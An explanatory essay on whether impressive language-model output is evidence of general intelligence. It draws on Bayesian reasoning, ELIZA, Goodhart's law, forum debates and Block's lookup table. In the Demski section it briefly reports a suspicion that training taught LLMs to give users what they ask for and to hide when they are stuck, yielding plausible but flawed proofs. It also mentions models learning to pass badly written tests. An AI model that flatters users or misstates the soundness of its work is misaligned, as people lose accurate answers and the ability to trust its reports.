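# Whether impressive AI output is evidence of general intelligence

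## How impressive output can count as evidence of intelligence

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. LLMs write essays, pass examinations and produce working computer programs, any of which would be a sign of intelligence in a person. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether these abilities are also a sign of intelligence in a machine. Their dispute is mostly about general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many different and unfamiliar domains. Skill in one domain is not enough, since a pocket calculator is better than any person at arithmetic and nobody considers it generally intelligent.

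Suppose a student and an LLM each write an essay on the causes of the French Revolution, and a teacher who doesn't know which is which gives both the same high mark. The teacher can infer from the student's essay that the student has probably read about the period, could defend the argument in conversation, and would do decent work on the Russian Revolution next term. The two essays are equally good, so any reason to draw different conclusions about the LLM has to come from what the teacher knows about how each essay was produced.

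One reply is that only behaviour matters. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) recounts that in 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, four founders of the field, defined the AI problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The LLM's essay is a success by that definition. But the definition sets a goal for engineers, and it leaves open what else a machine can do, given that it behaved this way once.

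### Capacity and performance

Performance is what a system did on one occasion, and capacity is what it is able to do across circumstances. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, usually call capacity "competence". Performance doesn't always match competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the examples of a student who lacks the knowledge but passes by cheating, and one who has the knowledge but fails from nerves. They also define the two terms without presupposing a human mind. Performance is how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

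Teachers infer students' ability from their performance, and this mostly works for two reasons. First, human skills correlate. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others, so a good essay is some evidence of ability in mathematics and even in sorting out a muddled train timetable. Second, nobody has read most of what has been written. A student can't have memorised a good essay for every title a teacher might set, so the practical way for a human to produce good essays on demand is to be able to think about the subject.

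Neither fact necessarily holds for LLMs. Developers train them on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so recall and recombination are a serious alternative explanation for any single good essay. Whether their skills correlate as human skills do is an empirical question. Millière and Rathkopf argue more generally that inferences from psychological experiments rest on background assumptions about how humans operate, and that there is no prior reason to expect those assumptions to hold for LLMs.

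A person who writes fluently about a subject usually understands something of it, but this may not be true of a language model. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) distinguishes knowing the rules and patterns of a language from being able to understand and use it in the world, and notes that the two rely on different mechanisms in the human brain. According to the paper, the LLMs of the time were surprisingly good at the first but inconsistent at the second. That assessment is now old, but the distinction shows how a machine could be fluent without understanding.

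### How much one essay should move the teacher

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the author has the capacity divided by the probability that the author lacks it, both judged before reading the essay. The likelihood ratio is the probability that an author with the capacity would write an essay this good, divided by the probability that an author without it would.

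Suppose the teacher starts with a 20% probability that the student has the capacity, or odds of 1:4. If 80% of students who have the capacity would write an essay this good, and only 10% of those who lack it would, the likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 8:4, or 2:1, which raises the probability to 67%.

If an LLM wrote an equally good essay, the teacher's estimate might hardly change, even with the same prior. Perhaps an LLM with the capacity would write such an essay 90% of the time, and an LLM without it 60% of the time. The ratio is then 1.5, so the odds rise from 0.25:1 to 0.375:1, and the probability rises from 20% to 27%.

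These numbers are illustrative. People who disagree about LLMs can agree on the prior and on the quality of the essay. They dispute the likelihood ratio, especially its denominator, which is how often a system *without* general intelligence would write something this good.

More essays strengthen the evidence to the extent that they are independent. Five independent essays with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 7.6, nearly that of the single student essay. But if the LLM wrote the first essay well because its training text held hundreds of similar ones, the same explanation probably applies to the other four, and they add little. One essay on a topic that the training text couldn't have covered would be stronger evidence than a hundred on the French Revolution.

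The rule applies to failures too. On the LLM figures above, a bad essay has a ratio of 10% to 40%, or 0.25, which lowers the odds to 1:16. A failure would then be stronger evidence than a success, but only if a system with the capacity rarely fails for unrelated reasons. LLMs often do. For example, they became notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". An LLM receives text in chunks called tokens, so the word may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model has no direct access to the letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likens this to a limit of perception and concludes that it doesn't support any strong inference about the model's cognitive capacities.

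Unequal test conditions can mislead in the same way. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which humans beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences. The humans had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did at least as well as the humans.

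There is no settled way to measure what an LLM is capable of. A tester can ask the model which of two sentences is grammatical, or check which one it assigns the higher probability. The two methods give different results, and the model often does better when its probabilities are measured directly. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance, though it notes that researchers still debate whether this distinction is useful for AI models. Some version of the distinction seems hard to do without, since a teacher judging a piece of work wants to know what its author could do next.

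### How developers make a language model

The denominator of the ratio depends on how LLMs learn to write. Developers first train the network to predict the next word at each point in a vast body of human writing, while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to make the word the human writer used more probable. This alone produces very good imitation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that automatic detection of machine-written text has become difficult or even impossible. Next comes preference training, in which human raters compare answers and developers train the model towards those the raters prefer, or those a second model predicts they would prefer. Developers also use reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), where the reward depends on an automatic check, such as whether the output passes a test or gives the correct answer. This kind of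 training produced models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

The training stages reward different things. Text prediction rewards matching what the human writer put next, including the mistakes. Preference training rewards what a rater likes, which may be a confident but wrong answer. Training with automatic checks gives no reward to a program that fails its tests, however elegant it looks.

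Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. If a government funds schools by exam results, teachers drill past papers, and marks can rise without any gain in understanding. People have long used impressiveness, meaning how intelligent an output makes its source seem, as a rough measure of one another's intelligence. The AI researcher Cole Wyeth argues that with LLMs it has become a target. If so, a system without general intelligence is more likely to produce an impressive essay, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1 and the essay is weaker evidence. Checkable results are also a target, and a model can learn to pass a badly written test, but passing doesn't depend on how the answer strikes a reader.

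### The ELIZA effect and the AI effect

People both overestimated and underestimated machines long before LLMs. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding or intelligence because its output resembles a person's. It is named after a program that MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s.

Weizenbaum (1966) showed that his program ELIZA produced its replies with a few simple text operations. It scanned the user's sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranking one, matched the sentence against a template attached to that keyword, and rearranged the pieces. Given "It seems that you hate me", a template picked out the words between "you" and "me", and a rule placed them after "What makes you think I". The program would have handled any other verb the same way. When it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or reworked something the user had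 typed earlier.

ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, a role Weizenbaum chose because patients assume that a therapist has a reason for asking even basic questions. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient takes this as a sign of some purpose rather than ignorance of boats. The user supplies the knowledge and insight that the program lacks. Weizenbaum judged understanding by whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what it was told, and ELIZA discarded nearly all of that information.

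Weizenbaum's later account of ELIZA's users made the program famous. His secretary had watched him build it for months and knew what it was. She typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. In 1976 he wrote that short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", a passage that the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) reproduces. This is weak evidence because it is one anecdote, and wanting privacy while typing about her feelings doesn't mean she thought the machine understood them. The project also found several versions of ELIZA's most quoted conversation, along with signs that someone tidied the text before publication. The story makes it plausible that the effect exists but gives very little indication of how large or common it is.

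Weizenbaum was interested in such illusions before he wrote ELIZA. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) points to his short 1962 article, "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", about a simple strategy for the board game gomoku that gave an illusion of spontaneity. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) contrasts this with the aim of the mathematician Alan Turing, who asked in 1950 whether a machine could learn to converse so well that ordinary people would mistake it for a human. Gonçalves says LLMs can now pass this test, but on his reading a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. Turing said in 1951 that it would be a gross form of cheating to arrange a machine's "education" so that it automatically built up a structure intended in advance. By that standard, whether an LLM qualifies would depend on how much of its training is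 learning and how much is preparation for convincing the judges.

The AI effect is people's tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine masters it. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, that each time somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve some simple informal problem, critics said that this wasn't thinking. In his CV, the computer scientist Larry Tesler says that in about 1970 he put it as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", and complains that people usually misquote him. Turing met a similar response in 1949, before computers could play chess well. Gonçalves reports that Turing was content with chess as a test of machine intelligence until his critics dismissed the game as rule-bound and demanded mastery of language.

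Weizenbaum's 1966 paper opens by describing the AI effect, years before the term was current. Once a program's workings are explained plainly enough, he wrote, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. He wanted this to happen to ELIZA, and he was right. Changing one's mind after an explanation is sometimes good reasoning, because the explanation shows that a system without the capacity could do the task. This raises the probability of seeing the same output without the capacity, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

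Some explanations of how a system produces its output undermine that output as evidence of intelligence, but others don't. Millière and Rathkopf use addition to show the difference. A system that looks up sums in a table of memorised answers can't add, because it fails on sums outside the table. A network that has learned a general procedure can add, even if its procedure is nothing like the one children learn at school. Both systems can be fully explained, but they differ in how far their success extends to new cases.

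Researchers are prone to both errors, though not always equally. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes that people most often cite the gap between performance and competence to discount an LLM's successes, and that the gap should make them just as careful about its failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the primatologist Frans de Waal's term "anthropodenial" for dismissing a capacity because an animal or machine doesn't show it in a recognisably human way, or for setting standards that humans wouldn't meet either.

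### Three positions

Some people think impressive output is misleading because training has selected LLMs for output that people find impressive. On this view, LLMs look more intelligent than they are, and their output is much weaker evidence of intelligence than the same output from a person would be. Others think LLMs already show general intelligence, because they now do so many different things so well that no system without it could plausibly do the same. Still others think intelligence has parts, and that LLMs have some of them and lack others, so a good essay can be strong evidence of one ability and almost no evidence of another.

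## The case that the impression is misleading

In early 2025 Cole Wyeth posted a comment on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, arguing that LLMs are probably less smart than they seem. With its unstated steps filled in, his argument runs:

1. AI companies mainly optimise LLMs to seem smart to people, especially to the technically minded people who use them often, and they spend a lot of money and talent on it.
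2. Seeming smart is only a proxy for being smart.
3. By Goodhart's law, optimising hard for a proxy tends to separate it from its target.
4. So LLMs are probably less smart than they seem, and the gap is widest for the frequent users whom the companies most want to impress.

Frequent users may overrate AI output even though they have also seen the most mistakes. Similarly, if a winemaker adjusts every vintage until one critic likes it, that critic will overrate the wine, however experienced they are.

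The premise about what companies optimise for is the easiest to doubt. Wyeth presented it as his impression, without evidence about how any company trains its models. Companies also need programmers to keep paying, and programmers notice when code doesn't run. Still, even if seeming smart isn't the main target, it is enough for the argument that a good part of the training pushes towards qualities that readers mistake for intelligence.

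The argument also assumes that readers haven't already allowed for an LLM's training when they judge how smart it is. Someone who knows that LLMs write confidently about everything, and marks them down for it, may judge them correctly or even too harshly.

### Intelligence as a by-product

People normally treat impressiveness as a result of intelligence. Wyeth suggested that the reverse may be true for LLMs, and that they gained some intelligence because it helped companies build something impressive.

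A restaurant owner who cares only about reviews will probably still learn to cook, because good food is one way to get good reviews. But the best dishes will be the ones reviewers order, and the rest of the menu will get little effort. If LLMs are similar, they should be most capable where their audience can tell good work from bad. Elsewhere, work that only looks good is easier to produce and earns the same reward.

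Impressiveness is still some evidence of intelligence when the cause is reversed, because Bayes' rule doesn't depend on which came first. If impressing people takes some intelligence, an impressive LLM probably has some. Wyeth accepted this, and thought LLMs were probably more generally intelligent than anything else people had built, though with some pieces of intelligence missing.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

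The weak conclusion is that LLMs are less smart than they seem. Wyeth, who has since revised his view of LLM progress, had also begun to suspect a much stronger one, that LLMs weren't really good for anything except seeming smart.

The weak conclusion follows from the steps above, provided that readers haven't already corrected for the effect. The strong conclusion also requires that training added a lot to the appearance of ability and very little to ability itself, which Goodhart's law doesn't imply. For example, even pupils who drill past exam papers usually end up knowing more.

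Wyeth supported the strong conclusion with his own experience. He guessed that LLMs had multiplied his productivity by 0.99, because the time he lost trying them slightly outweighed the benefit of the rare bug they fixed. He said the figure was close to 1 only because he seldom used them. He thought many other people did worse, because LLMs acted on them as a superstimulus, an exaggerated version of something that people already find attractive. This is weak evidence for such a broad claim, since it is one person's guess about a tool he rarely uses.

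The strong conclusion is also about usefulness rather than intelligence, so someone could refute it by showing that LLMs are very useful, without showing that they are generally intelligent.

### A model of capacity and polish

A simple model gives an idea of how large the discount should be. Let a system's impression S be the sum of its capacity C and its polish P:

S = C + P

Polish is anything that makes the system seem intelligent without adding to what it can do, such as a confident tone or a compliment to the user. Suppose that capacity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) across systems, with mean 0 and variance 1, so that a system with C = 1 is one standard deviation above average. Polish follows its own normal distribution, independent of capacity, with mean m and variance v. Someone who sees only the impression should then expect a capacity of

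E[C | S] = (S − m) / (1 + v)

Subtracting m removes the polish that a typical system has. What remains varies across systems with variance 1 + v. Capacity contributes 1 of that, so it gets 1/(1 + v) of the credit. For a very impressive system, with S = 3, the formula gives:

| Average polish (m) | Variance of polish (v) | Expected capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

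The estimate halves when polish varies between systems, even if it averages zero. A system that scores 3 probably has more polish than most, just as a student who comes top in one exam is probably able but was probably also lucky with the questions.

When average polish is 1 as well, the expected capacity is only a third of the impression. But it is still one standard deviation above average, and there is about a 92% chance that the system's true capacity is above average too. The model therefore supports the weak conclusion and gives no help to the strong one. ("Average" here means average for the systems being compared. Nothing in the model fixes how much capacity would count as general intelligence.)

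If intelligence is a by-product of the effort to impress people, as Wyeth suggests, the estimate is higher. For example, if that effort raises the average capacity of systems from 0 to 1, the expected capacity in the last row rises from 1 to 1.5.

In this statistical model, a more impressive release need not be more capable. Suppose a company's old AI model scored 3 and its new one scores 4. If polish rose from an average of 1 to 2 between releases while its variance stayed at 1, the expected capacity of both AI models is 1.

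The strong conclusion requires different assumptions. One is that average polish is 3, so polish alone explains the impression and the expected capacity is 0. Another is that polish doesn't follow a bell curve. Suppose 10% of systems have a trick worth 3 units of polish and the rest have no polish. A system that scores 3 then has either the trick and an average capacity, or no trick and a capacity of 3. Capacities of 3 are so rare that the first case is about ten times as likely, and the expected capacity falls to about 0.27.

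A lot depends on whether it is easier to make a system's output very polished than to make the system very capable. ELIZA showed that it can be, at least for a short conversation in which the program imitates a therapist. It is much harder to think of a trick that would produce a long, working computer program that does what the user wanted.

### What users replied

Several people answered Wyeth by describing what LLMs did for them. One reported immense productivity gains, compared made-up answers to the spam and misinformation people tolerate online, and was 95% certain that Wyeth was missing out. That user still agreed that LLMs weren't generally intelligent. Another thought the comparison was too kind to LLMs, because their errors are harder to predict and their answers are harder to judge without seeing the source.

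Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer Wyeth had named as an example of an enthusiast, had written that AI didn't speed up his writing much but made him more than ten times as productive at coding. If that is even roughly right, the strong conclusion is false, at least for code. But these are anecdotes from people who chose to reply, and LLMs could also inflate people's sense of their own productivity, so settling the matter requires measuring it.

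The AI safety researcher Abram Demski mostly sided with Wyeth. He had repeatedly tried to use LLMs for research, and found that they made things up almost every time an accurate answer would have been useful to him. But he thought they were good for studying established mathematics, as long as the student checked their answers.

Demski also reported one person's plausible claim that LLMs had made them ten times as productive at explaining technical ideas about AI safety. This person had written a long, blunt document listing common mistakes and the right answer to each. They gave Claude, Anthropic's LLM, the document and an email they had received, and Claude wrote a polite and persuasive reply. The person had already supplied the knowledge, so Claude only had to present it well. Polish is useful in itself for a job like this, so even a system with far more polish than capacity could be worth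 having.

Demski suggested two ways in which people come to overrate LLMs. First, they often test an LLM on easier questions, which it handles well, and then assume it does equally well on harder ones. But if a system without much capacity would also get the easy questions right, the test has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is very weak evidence. Second, they trust an LLM's answers outside their own field even after seeing it make mistakes within it. A historian may catch an LLM making errors about medieval taxation and then trust its medical advice. This is called Gell-Mann amnesia, and the usual example is a reader who notices a newspaper's mistakes about his own subject but trusts the rest of its coverage.

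### Learning from human text

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about existential risk from AI, also thinks the impression is misleading, but his argument doesn't depend on companies wanting to impress anyone. When a person talks sensibly about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, a listener can infer that she has a feel for the objects she describes. She could recognise the same structure in a new setting, or sense which facts would still hold if it lost one of its properties. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen argues that this inference doesn't hold for LLMs.

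His explanation is that developers optimise LLMs for tasks that are quick, easy to score and well covered by examples. Many of the best signs of understanding have none of these features. It may take months to find out whether someone can develop a new idea, there is no agreed way to score the attempt, and few people have written down how they did it. People also notice and talk about quick, clear tasks, so the tasks LLMs are trained to do well are the ones that get attention. An LLM can do very well on them without the understanding that the same performance would indicate in a person.

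The essay also describes a "missing update". People see an LLM do something impressive and rightly conclude that it is more generally intelligent than they expected. According to Benson-Tilsen, they should also conclude that the task takes less general intelligence than they thought.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an LLM has general intelligence and, independently, an 80% chance that a certain task requires it. The LLM will succeed if it has general intelligence or if the task doesn't require it, and will otherwise fail. If it succeeds, the probability that it has general intelligence rises from 20% to 56%, and the probability that the task requires it falls from 80% to 44%. Someone who was instead certain that the task requires general intelligence would have to conclude from the same success that the LLM has it.

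Benson-Tilsen took the argument further in a 2025 dialogue with Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. They mainly disagreed about how soon AI will match or overtake people at nearly everything, but much of the dialogue was about what LLMs' performance shows. Benson-Tilsen argued that it shows less than it seems to, because LLMs did badly on truly novel tasks, needed far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and did much less with their knowledge than an equally knowledgeable person would.

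He traced some of this to what human writing leaves out. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and rarely describe the false starts, the half-formed ideas they dropped after a second, or the hunches that told them where to look. An LLM trained on those proofs gets the results of discovery but hardly any of the process. Benson-Tilsen contrasted this with how children learn. A child works out largely on her own what a chair is and later attaches the word to it, whereas an LLM mostly takes the concept from people who already have it.

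This also affects what people should infer from the speed of progress. Demski compared AI to water behind a dam, whose recent rise is a reason to expect it to overflow soon. Benson-Tilsen replied that another dam upstream had just opened, and was now fully open. The upstream water stands for human text. LLMs quickly became more capable by learning from it, but that is little evidence of what will happen once developers have used the text up.

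### Demski's replies

Demski accepted much of this. He could discuss textbook category theory with an LLM at length and find no flaw in its explanations, but when he asked it to apply the ideas in a slightly new way, it made basic mistakes. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, he typically got something plausible that contained an elementary error, often assuming what it was supposed to prove. Newer models still made these errors, but he found them harder to spot, as we would expect if the models' output were becoming more polished. This is one user's experience, though, and he hadn't yet tried the category theory questions on models trained to reason step by step.

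He disagreed about the cause. He suspected that LLMs can often recognize a valid proof step, but that training has taught them to give users what they asked for and not to say when they are stuck. If so, the bad proofs are failures of performance, and better training could fix them without any new capacity. But this would confirm part of Wyeth's suspicion, because training would have taught the models to please people at the expense of being right.

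Demski also thought that dependence on human text was a feature of one stage of training. A model that only imitates people can't do better than the people it imitates. Preference training raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, since many people who couldn't write a great novel can tell that one is great. Training on checkable results raises it again, because an automatic check can confirm an answer that no human could have found. His point applies to Wyeth's argument too, because an automatic check doesn't depend on whether the output impresses anyone. It has less force against Benson-Tilsen's argument, because Benson-Tilsen already accepts that LLMs will do well wherever results are easy to score.

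The two also disagreed about whether LLMs have any creativity. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new. Demski thought LLMs were mostly crystallised and a little bit fluid. He cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained an LLM only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and found that it could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen answered that the model had only attached a label to ideas it already had, which he considered the less important part of learning a concept. He still allowed that a trained LLM has a tiny amount of fluid intelligence. Neither went as far as Wyeth, who suspected that LLMs are good only for seeming smart.

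Demski had expected conversation this fluent to come with much more understanding, and was surprised when it didn't. He concluded that AI advances in small steps, that abilities people had expected together were arriving separately, and that the missing ones might well follow. Still, the argument led him to lower his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%.

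Demski's most serious complaint was that Benson-Tilsen's reasoning resembled a "god of the gaps" argument, which credits God with whatever science hasn't yet explained. If "creativity" just means whatever LLMs can't do yet, then by definition they can never be creative. Making predictions helps guard against this, and Benson-Tilsen made some. He thought that in the next few years LLMs probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own, match the models of the time using 1/300 as much training data, or come up unaided with many new concepts that mathematicians found as interesting as their colleagues' ideas.

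When a commenter later asked about open mathematical problems that LLMs had solved, Benson-Tilsen said the solutions had changed his mind very little. He argued that proving something new is a much broader category than inventing a concept that other mathematicians take up, which is consistent with his prediction. But he added that even inventing new concepts might turn out not to require much progress towards general intelligence, which weakens the prediction as a test.

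The missing update doesn't justify dismissing every success. In the calculation above, the person was only 80% sure beforehand that the task required general intelligence, so they could plausibly conclude that it was easier than it looked. Someone who was 99% sure should raise the probability that the LLM has general intelligence from 20% to 96% after seeing it succeed. How much a success should change a sceptic's mind therefore depends on how confident the sceptic was beforehand that the task required general intelligence.

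## The case that the evidence already shows general intelligence

In the 2026 *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued that current LLMs are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. The group consisted of two philosophers, a machine learning researcher and a linguist. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Microsoft researchers had already found "sparks of AGI", or artificial general intelligence, in OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The *Nature* article made a much stronger claim, and critics published several replies over the next few months.

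### What the argument counts as general intelligence

The argument begins with a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost every cognitive task a human can. Chen and colleagues divide this into breadth, meaning ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they judge how much is enough by comparison with clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

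As Erika Johnson reported for the University of California, where all four work, they also say that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking, or superintelligence (intellectual ability beyond any human's). Their principle is that nobody should demand more of a machine than of a person.

The principle is fair, but it can mislead when people apply it to one weakness at a time. The philosophy news site Daily Nous reported on the article in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, where one commenter, David Duffy, compared LLMs to people with neurological conditions, such as those who can't recall earlier conversations, and noted that such people can still be generally intelligent. That may be true of people with any one of these conditions, but it doesn't follow that someone with all of them would be generally intelligent.

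The evidence comes in three levels. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. Johnson mentions a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second is expert work: gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think that the best LLMs have reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to insist on the third because hardly any humans reach it.

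### Inference to the best explanation

The argument from these achievements to intelligence is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, explain the evidence better than its rivals. Someone who comes home to a chewed slipper, a tipped-over bin and muddy paw prints concludes that the dog got in. A burglar could have left the same mess, but very few would. The dog is the better explanation because it makes all the evidence likely, was plausible beforehand, and doesn't need an extra assumption for each piece of evidence.

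People judge one another's minds this way too. An accountant's clients judge whether she understands tax by talking to her and seeing how she handles their returns, not by looking inside her head. Chen and colleagues argue that machines should be judged the same way. They hold that no single test is decisive but that the evidence accumulates, and that people credit each other with general intelligence on much less evidence than LLMs have already provided.

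The conclusion depends on how well general intelligence does against the other explanations. An LLM's success has at least three that rarely apply to a person's:

- **Memorisation:** the training text contained the question, or one very like it, along with the answer.
- **Recombination:** the LLM puts together pieces of human writing, so the intelligence in its output is the writers'.
- **Selection for appearance:** developers trained the LLM towards whatever makes output look intelligent.

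The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, compared judging AI output to buying fruit. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learned that many people had been working hard on realistic fakes, and that the shop might stock them, a glance would no longer be enough. Maudlin argues that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the available information, including how the thing came about, so it is not a bias to trust a person's essay more than an LLM's.

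He is right about that, but his argument only weakens the inference. A shopper who suspects fakes can still cut the apple open.

Some tests are better than others at ruling out rival explanations to general intelligence. Suppose someone thinks that memorisation, recombination and general intelligence are equally likely to explain an LLM's abilities, and the LLM then solves a problem that has never appeared in print. To use invented numbers, a system that only memorised might manage this 1% of the time, one that recombined human writing 30% of the time, and a generally intelligent one 60% of the time. The probability of memorisation then falls from 33% to 1%, that of general intelligence rises to 66%, and that of recombination stays at 33%. A success can therefore nearly rule out one rival explanation without making another less likely.

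Recombination is also hard to test, because people rarely say what it couldn't produce. Critics often describe it in terms of interpolation (filling the gaps between known examples) and extrapolation (going beyond them). In the comments on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one reader argued that LLMs can only interpolate, but added that most of what humans do is interpolation, even in science. Another replied that the distinction is hard to apply to LLMs, because a new question can differ from the training text in so many ways that nearly every new question counts as extrapolation. Recombination is an alternative to general intelligence only if it predicts failures. If it covers nearly everything people do, it is a theory of how general intelligence works.

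*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) takes up the rival explanation that LLMs seem intelligent because they were selected to appear so. Salvaggio argues that engineers designed LLMs to deceive people who judge minds by behaviour, and that it is circular to build a system with certain tests and then evaluate it with the same ones. This argument is close to Wyeth's, and it is strongest against the first level of evidence, where the test is whether a conversation seems human. It is weaker against code, because a program either runs or it doesn't. Salvaggio more or less accepts this, and he finds it hard to distinguish a machine that behaves as if it can code from one that can.

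Training someone on a task and then testing them on the same task isn't always a mistake. Flight schools teach pilots to land planes and then test them on it. This is a problem only if someone could pass the test without having the ability.

### Block's lookup table

In principle, a machine with no intelligence could pass any test of conversation. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour, with one side always sounding like an ordinary person. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further remark, it does the same with the conversations that match everything said so far. The machine has a good reply to anything the judge might say, but it only looks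 replies up. Block concluded that it has no intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it.

Block didn't think that the processing has to be like ours. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, and psychologists then discovered that their minds worked quite differently from human ones, he thought it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they weren't intelligent. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes his explanation of why the lookup table isn't intelligent, and attributes the failure to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If that is right, behaviour might be enough to settle whether a system is intelligent.

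Block also considered whether a system without intelligence could behave intelligently in every situation because it had an overwhelming desire to appear intelligent. He thought anything that good at pretending would have to be intelligent. The lookup table can behave intelligently without being intelligent because its programmers worked out its responses in advance. His remark suggests that as LLMs are selected for seeming smart in more varied situations, it gets harder for them to seem smart without being smart, unless they have some equivalent of the table.

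The table couldn't exist. Suppose the judge has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, which is far too few. The table needs a reply to every possible sequence of remarks, so a conversation of *n* exchanges requires 1,000ⁿ entries. By the 27th exchange that is 10⁸¹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

Maudlin thinks the table's size doesn't matter, because Block's example is about what intelligence is. The example does show that the informal definition in the *Nature* article is too broad, since the table could do any cognitive task that people can do by typing. But behaviour can be excellent evidence of intelligence without being the same thing as intelligence. The idea of a machine that nobody could build doesn't weaken that evidence, just as it doesn't make anyone doubt that a fluent stranger is intelligent.

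LLMs bring back part of the worry because they don't need a stored reply to everything a person might say. People tend to ask similar questions, such as how to word a resignation letter or why the sky is blue. A system with a vast store of text could answer many of them by finding a near match and changing the details to fit. It would be far smaller than Block's table and would still do well in most conversations.

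A system that only looked up stored answers would struggle with unusual requests. If a request combines four features, and each has 1,000 options, there are a trillion possible requests, and the training text can have held good answers to only a small fraction of them. A system that handles them reliably must have some general way of combining the features. That is more than looking things up, though it may not amount to intelligence. Maudlin says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good output without being larger than the universe. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

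### Goals, learning, bodies and mistakes

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, several about things people have and LLMs lack. The hardest to dismiss is that LLMs don't set their own goals. The researchers accept that the systems of the time didn't, and that even coding agents typically acted only when a user gave them a task. But they deny that intelligence requires autonomy. They compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that gives accurate answers, but only when asked.

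Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, thought this was much too hasty. He found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. A reader of Leiter Reports developed this idea, arguing that in an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so the system has to work out what is worth doing. If only the user can do that, the reader said, the general intelligence is the user's. The reader also rejected the comparison with the Oracle, because people believed there was a divine purpose behind her answers.

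This argument does not distinguish final goals from the smaller goals that serve them. A lawyer who takes every case that comes in hasn't chosen whom to defend, but she still decides which witnesses to call and what to do when one of them changes his story, and nobody credits her intelligence to her clients. Another reader of Leiter Reports pointed to research in which models set themselves subgoals and came back to them after reaching a dead end, and thought LLMs lack independent goals mainly because companies want predictable products. Still, deciding what is worth doing is a cognitive task that most adults manage, so a system that can't do it has a gap under the article's own definition. That definition requires "almost all cognitive tasks", which allows for one such gap but not many.

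Another objection is that children learn concepts from a few examples, whereas LLMs need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one year. This is a good reply if intelligence is what someone can do now, but if it includes the ability to learn, the faster player is more likely to pick up an unfamiliar game. Elisa Freschi argued on Daily Nous that the difference in data is too large to be only a difference in speed, and that a baby recognises a pattern where an LLM relies on the quantity of data. Duffy doubted that this made the two processes impossible to compare.

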